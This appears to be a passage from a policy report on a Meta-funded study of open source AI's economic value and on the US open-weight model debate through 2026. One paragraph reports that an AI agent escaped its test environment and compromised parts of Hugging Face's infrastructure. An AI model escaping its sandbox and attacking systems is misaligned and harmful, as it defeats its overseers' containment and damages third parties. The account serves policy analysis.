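It has held up much less well for people starting their careers. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their peers' employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The 19 percent is a difference between two groups, so it doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job. Much of the gap could come from companies hiring fewer beginners, which a survey question about cutting staff would probably miss.

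Whether AI caused the gap is still in dispute. Brookings, a US think tank, describes this kind of research as analyzing how employment correlates with an occupation's exposure to AI. Exposure means that AI could do some of the work, so a company in an exposed field may not use AI at all. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, but ChatGPT only came out in November of that year. An unusual hiring boom also peaked in 2022, and PwC's count of job advertisements shows it fading in 2023, so some of the early decline was probably the end of that boom. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap had kept widening since August 2025, which a boom that ended in 2023 does not explain well.

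Hermansen and Osborne could not have known any of this in May 2025, though there was a hint in the PwC publication they used for the 25 percent wage premium. PwC found that job advertisements grew by 58 percent between 2019 and 2023 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and by 80 percent in the least exposed. By 2026, the foundation's own European survey showed a net hiring effect of minus 3 percent for entry-level technical jobs.

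## How was the report used in the US debate over open-weight models?

Meta and the Linux Foundation launched the report in Washington, where the main question about open-weight models was whether the government should restrict them, leave them alone or promote them.

The economic case for promoting open-weight models is that a start-up or a hospital can build on an advanced model without training its own or depending on a single vendor. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta and the Linux Foundation, made that case to policymakers in a joint letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026). Rivalry with China is another argument. Meta predicted in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that a global standard for open models would emerge "whether the United States engages or not", and wanted American models to provide it.

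The main argument for restriction is that nobody can recall released weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, argues that developers who publish weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The signatories of the July letter concede that developers cannot control released weights, but reply that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

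One incident supports both sides of the debate. An agent running on OpenAI's models escaped its test environment and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* recounts that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai completed the analysis. A model that doesn't refuse such work is as useful to attackers as it is to their victims.

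### The launch

On 21 May 2025, Meta and the foundation's research arm held a free roundtable in Washington on the findings. The event page, Linux Foundation's *Roundtable* (2025), says the two "have collaborated to assess" the impact of open source AI, while Meta's announcement the same day uses the more specific word "commissioned". The announcement uses Llama as its example of open source AI throughout and mentions grants Meta had awarded to small businesses under the Llama name.

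Meta also paid for an article on Axios, a news site popular with congressional staff and lobbyists. The article, *New research*, is labeled "A message from: Meta" and discloses that the company commissioned the report. It says Llama has been downloaded 1.2 billion times and that models like it "are becoming the industry standard". It ends by linking the research to Meta's continued advocacy of openness but doesn't ask for any particular law.

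The day after the roundtable, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July. Amodei called a ten-year preemption "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Neither Meta's announcement nor its Axios article mentions the ban, and the timing alone doesn't show a connection.

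### Who cited it

Most later uses of the report come from Meta, the Linux Foundation or the technology press. There is no known citation of it in agency filings, congressional testimony or state bill debates, but with so many documents, one would be easy to miss.

Part of the explanation is that the report came out after two relevant federal consultations had closed. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) consulted the public on open weights in early 2024. Meta (2024) told it that open source lets developers build on foundations that "would otherwise be prohibitively costly", so the company was making the economic case 14 months before the report came out. The White House later received more than 10,000 comments on its planned AI Action Plan, many of them in favour of open source, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source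 offerings, respondents say* (2025). Just Security notes that the deadline for those comments was 15 March 2025, two months before the report was published, so commenters could not cite it.

Writers in 2026 could have cited the report, which was published in 2025. Ramaswamy and Perault's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (2026) set out the policy agenda of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argued against treating open models as the problem. The Open Source Initiative made its own case in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), and the policy paper *Beyond the Binary* (2026) was an attempt to weigh benefits against risks. The table shows the economic evidence used in these publications and in the July letter.

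| Publication | Main economic evidence |
|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and Perault | $8.8 trillion value of open source software; $25 billion in savings if users had switched to open models in 2025 |
| American Action Forum | Closed models cost six times as much; $24.8 billion in potential savings; open models handle about 25 percent of AT&T's AI use |
| Open Source Initiative | Data on prices, quality and usage from Stanford, Mozilla and Hugging Face |
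| *Beyond the Binary* | Estimates for open science and open source software |
| NVIDIA (joint letter) | No figures |

None of these documents uses the report to make its economic case. *Beyond the Binary* describes specific studies of the economic impact of advanced open-weight models as "limited" and infers the models' value from that of open source software, much as Hermansen and Osborne had done. The joint letter's omission is the most surprising, because its signers included Meta, which had paid for the report, and the Linux Foundation, which had published it, though open letters often leave out figures.

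Frank Nagle, the Linux Foundation's economist, co-wrote the papers that produced the $8.8 trillion figure and both savings figures, so he has had more visible influence on this debate than the foundation's report. Ramaswamy and Perault introduce him only as an economist, and the American Action Forum refers to "a recent study". His ties to the foundation are therefore less clear in their papers than Meta's funding is in the report.

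Some of the lobbying did not rely on economic estimates. ITIF's *The State of Open-Source AI and Why It Matters* (2025), the summary of a briefing in a House office building, opens with the narrowing performance gap between the best open-weight and closed models, from about 8 percent in early 2024 to 1.7 percent a year later. In California, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in objecting to a transparency bill that would have required developers to revoke licences when users broke certain rules. Open source licences are designed to be irrevocable, so the objection did not depend on the economic value of open models.

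### What changed in the retelling

The most serious error in the press concerned the 3.5 multiplier, an estimate of what companies would spend on software if open source software didn't exist. ITPro misreported it as a comparison of AI models, saying a company using closed models would spend about 3.5 times as much on software as one using open models. Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over open source AI claims* made the same mistake, giving the figure as "over three times more".

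Meta's announcement had correctly referred to open source software, but it put the sentence under "Reduces costs" in a list of things that open source *AI* does, where a journalist could easily misread it. The misreading happens to understate the price difference between closed and open models, which Nagle and Yue later found to be about sixfold. However, their figure covers only the price of using a model, and there is no evidence that switching models cuts a company's total software spending by more than two-thirds.

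Meta made a similar mistake in its Axios article. The roundtable page predicts that AI will contribute $90 billion to $150 billion to construction and $40 billion to $70 billion to agriculture. The article attributes the same amounts to *open source* AI, even though closed models could produce these gains just as well. It also cites a boost to the world economy of up to $15.7 trillion by 2030, but attributes that to AI in general.

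In TFiR's summary of the report, 89 percent of AI adopters "said their AI stack is open source", which sounds like the whole stack. The wording in Meta's Axios article is more careful. There, adopters use "some form of open source technology in their AI infrastructure", which is closer to the survey question than the report's own wording.

Hilary Carter, the foundation's head of research, made stronger claims than the report. In the Axios article, she says the results "confirm" a "reassuringly positive" net effect of open source AI on the economy and workforce, although the report leaves the effect on workers to future research. In TFiR's *Open Source AI Is Creating Jobs, Not Destroying Them*, she says the study "positively correlated" the use of open source AI with economic growth and employee retention, but the study is a literature review and can only report correlations that others found.

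### Does it matter that Meta paid?

According to ITPro, critics suggested that Meta had essentially used the study to market Llama, and the Axios article fits that description. Industry-funded evidence also has a more general problem, because the client chooses the question. Meta asked about the benefits of open models, not their misuse, so even an entirely honest answer would give policymakers only part of what they need.

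In the report's defence, Meta's role was stated on the cover, in the announcement and in the Axios article, and the foundation promised to make the survey data public. That is a good answer to any charge of concealment but a weaker one to doubts about accuracy, because the survey data can't show which studies Hermansen and Osborne left out. Anyone could have compared the "50%+" claim with McKinsey's chart, but Meta still repeated it in the announcement and the Axios article.

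Checking evidence from interested parties seems more sensible than discarding it, since discarding it all would leave little to read. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from rules that burden open models, and David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, warns of regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up protecting large companies from competition. NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains when more organisations run their own. The McKinsey error would also be an error regardless of who paid for the report.

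### Why the benefits can't settle the question of risk

Even perfect figures on the benefits would leave the policy question open, because the case for restriction depends on how much danger open release adds. In its 2024 report, NTIA focused on this "marginal risk", the risk from openness beyond what closed models already pose. On a purely financial view, and supposing that a ban removed the added risk completely, it would be worthwhile if:

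added incidents per year × damage per incident > yearly benefit lost

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Nagle and Yue's upper estimate of what open models saved their users in 2025 is $1.23 billion. If that were the whole benefit, openness would have to cause more than one billion-dollar incident a year to justify a ban. For a trillion-dollar disaster, such as a severe pandemic, an added chance of about 1 in 800 per year would justify a ban.

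Any wider economic value of open models would raise these thresholds, and a calculation in dollars doesn't account well for deaths. A US ban also wouldn't remove the Chinese models that anyone can already download. But the result depends far more on the size and probability of a disaster than on any plausible correction to the savings, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. The American Action Forum calls the evidence of added risk limited and in some cases speculative. Limited evidence is a reason for caution about sweeping bans, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, especially as models become more capable.

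How much benefit companies would lose also depends on what the rule restricts. If the government restricted only the most capable models, a small company could keep using older and cheaper ones. A ban on open weights also wouldn't apply to PyTorch, though a company may be counted among the 89 percent just for using it.

### US policy up to December 2026

Federal officials had largely accepted the economic case before the report came out. In 2024, NTIA advised the government to monitor open models without restricting them. At the end of the Biden administration, the agency in charge of export controls left open weights out of a new rule because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", as Ramaswamy and Perault recount. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The plan came out two months after the roundtable, so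 its drafters could have read the report, but there is no sign that the report influenced them.

The US government moved towards closer oversight of AI models in 2026. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Then the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model at the time. The White House and Congress began to consider proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. The American Action Forum reports that one option was to put Chinese developers on a trade restriction list, which would cut off US companies without a licence.

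In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the new voluntary review would not cover open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the exemption is for open models made by US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

The White House AI review probably excluded American open-weight models because they were not thought capable enough to worry about. Otherwise the exclusion seems backwards, since a developer can withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one. Xinhua, China's state news agency, supports this explanation in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which reported that the review was for closed models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities and that open ones might face it later if they made a breakthrough.

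The White House left open models alone but did less to promote them. Later in August, it omitted open-weight AI from a list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026). In Congress, a bill to promote American open models passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. It would also require the Commerce Department to publish a comparison of their adoption, cost and performance with those of models from foreign adversaries (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). This comparison would give lawmakers better evidence on cost than the report did.

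By early December, Congress had three more ambitious proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that all three would let the government block dangerous models, and they mention no special treatment for open weights. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which matters most for open models because an order to withdraw one afterwards would come too late. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a heavy burden for developers who can't monitor or update the copies other people run.

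None of the three would override stronger state laws, but a bipartisan House draft in June would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Meta became less committed to open release. Ten weeks after the roundtable, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. The July letter Meta signed defends the freedom to publish weights but doesn't commit any signatory to publishing them. Also in July, OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) described the three years since Meta released Llama 2 as culminating in Moonshot's Kimi K3.
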